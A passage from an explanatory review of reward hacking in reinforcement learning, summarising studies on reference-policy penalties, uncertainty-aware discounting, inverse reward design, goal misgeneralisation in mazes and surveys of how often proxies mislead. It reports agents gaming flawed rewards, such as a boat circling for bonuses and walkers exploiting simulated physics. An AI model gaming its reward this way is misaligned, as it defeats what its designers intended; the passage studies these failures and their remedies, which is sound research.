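Opryshko and colleagues also compared their approach with a penalty like Laidlaw and colleagues', using the policy learned from the safe early data as the reference. On three of four grid tasks, with one way of constructing the policies, no penalty weight ranked the best policy above both the reference and the hacking policy in any of ten runs. Although this test compared finished policies rather than training new ones, it illustrates the drawback of staying near a reference that is far from the best behaviour.

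None of this would repair the distance reward itself. The method protects whatever the agent has already learned to value, so a flaw in the early data passes the check. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat that circles to collect bonuses, and the bicycle's one-sided progress reward would be another. They also ran into a version of the wall problem when the test runs in step 2 were too short, because a stationary hacking policy then beat a good one that had to cross low-reward states first.

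Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from disagreement among several value estimates and among three simulated human judges. On a 10-by-10 grid with three tempting traps, the agent visited the traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times with a standard method.

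This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The agent averaged a reward of 1.23, and the goal was worth 10, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal. One simulated judge gave erratic ratings specifically at the traps, which gave the method a clue to where the traps might be. Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size and the same number of final episodes.

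The tests on two simulated walkers, Hopper and Walker2d, are even harder to interpret. In Walker2d, Singha treats a return of about 110 as a sign of proper walking because a separate policy with a penalty for jerky joint movements averaged 108.3. The new method stayed near 110 while standard methods reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulated physics. But a method that simply learned less would also have had a low return.

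### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular training situations in mind and checks that the reward works there, so it is good evidence in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes, more precisely, that a designer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment. The program uses this assumption to infer which true rewards are plausible, then plans cautiously where those rewards differ.

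Suppose a designer trains a robot in an empty hall with minus the straight-line distance as its reward. A designer who cared about the length of the route would have written the same thing, because the two are equal there. Both remain plausible when the robot moves to a building with walls. In the earlier example of a wall with a 20-metre detour and a 30-step episode, the costs are:

| What the designer meant | Cost of waiting | Cost of the detour |
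|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 120 | 160 |
| Length of the route | 600 | 190 |

A robot that follows the written reward waits. One that minimises its worst possible cost takes the detour, because 190 is less than 600.

The assumption about designers is plausible in driving, where Knox and colleagues found that teams usually adjust their rewards by trial and error. But the robot can only consider meanings on its list. If the list has no entry for route length, the robot waits as before. If the list includes many ways unfamiliar ground could be bad, the robot may be too cautious to go anywhere new.

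### A right reward that trains a wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner, often ignoring the cheese. The reward was for reaching the cheese, but in training this was the same as reaching the corner.

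This is called goal misgeneralisation. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the agent earns a high reward in training and still acts capably in the new setting, but earns a low reward there. An agent that bumped into walls in the new mazes would instead have a capability failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that the difference matters because an agent planning its route towards the wrong goal gets there more efficiently when it has a more accurate model of its surroundings.

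A designer can tell a wrong reward from a wrong goal by calculating the training reward in the new setting. A robot that waits behind a wall under a straight-line distance reward may be earning the highest return available, in which case the reward is at fault. The maze agent earns little at the corner, so the problem is the goal it learned. Replacing straight-line distance with geodesic distance could help the robot, but it would not help an ant that learned to go to the far end of the maze because its goal was always there in training.

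The remedy for that ant is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that such training reduced the problem, but rare situations may still have too little influence on what the agent learns. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average success, though it can fail completely in that one maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore trains agents to reduce their largest shortfall from the best possible return in any one setting. In grid worlds, this training was more robust than training with ordinary random variation, although the methods did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

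### Rewards built to fail

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy could mislead some learner, but this is of limited help to an engineer with one robot and one learning algorithm. Experiments can measure how often proxies do mislead, but researchers often design them to produce failures. Opryshko and colleagues, for example, added the button to their environment themselves. Pan and colleagues built all nine of their proxies to be flawed, and four of them did no harm as the networks grew.

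Whether raising the proxy lowers the true reward can also depend on which reward the researchers call the true one. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the "true" reward is the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and many patients would call that an improvement. At the paper's prices, avoiding one $1,350 emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units of insulin at $0.32 each.

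A larger survey by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, is also inconclusive. The researchers examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, but they built three of the environments to provoke reward hacking. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes, and the researchers' own detectors labelled the rest.

Some failures were plainly accidental, such as the bicycle that circled and the image-goal agent that looped. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions, mostly told by the scientists involved, and generally leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. These accounts show that accidents happen in ordinary research, but not how often, because people write down the surprising cases and seldom mention the rewards that worked.

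Knox and colleagues chose papers for their review of driving rewards by subject, not for their failures, so it is a more representative sample than a list of known failures. Most of the rewards they checked had the crash-or-park fault, yet they found only one mild case of a trained car exploiting a loophole. That count also depends on what the original teams noticed and reported.
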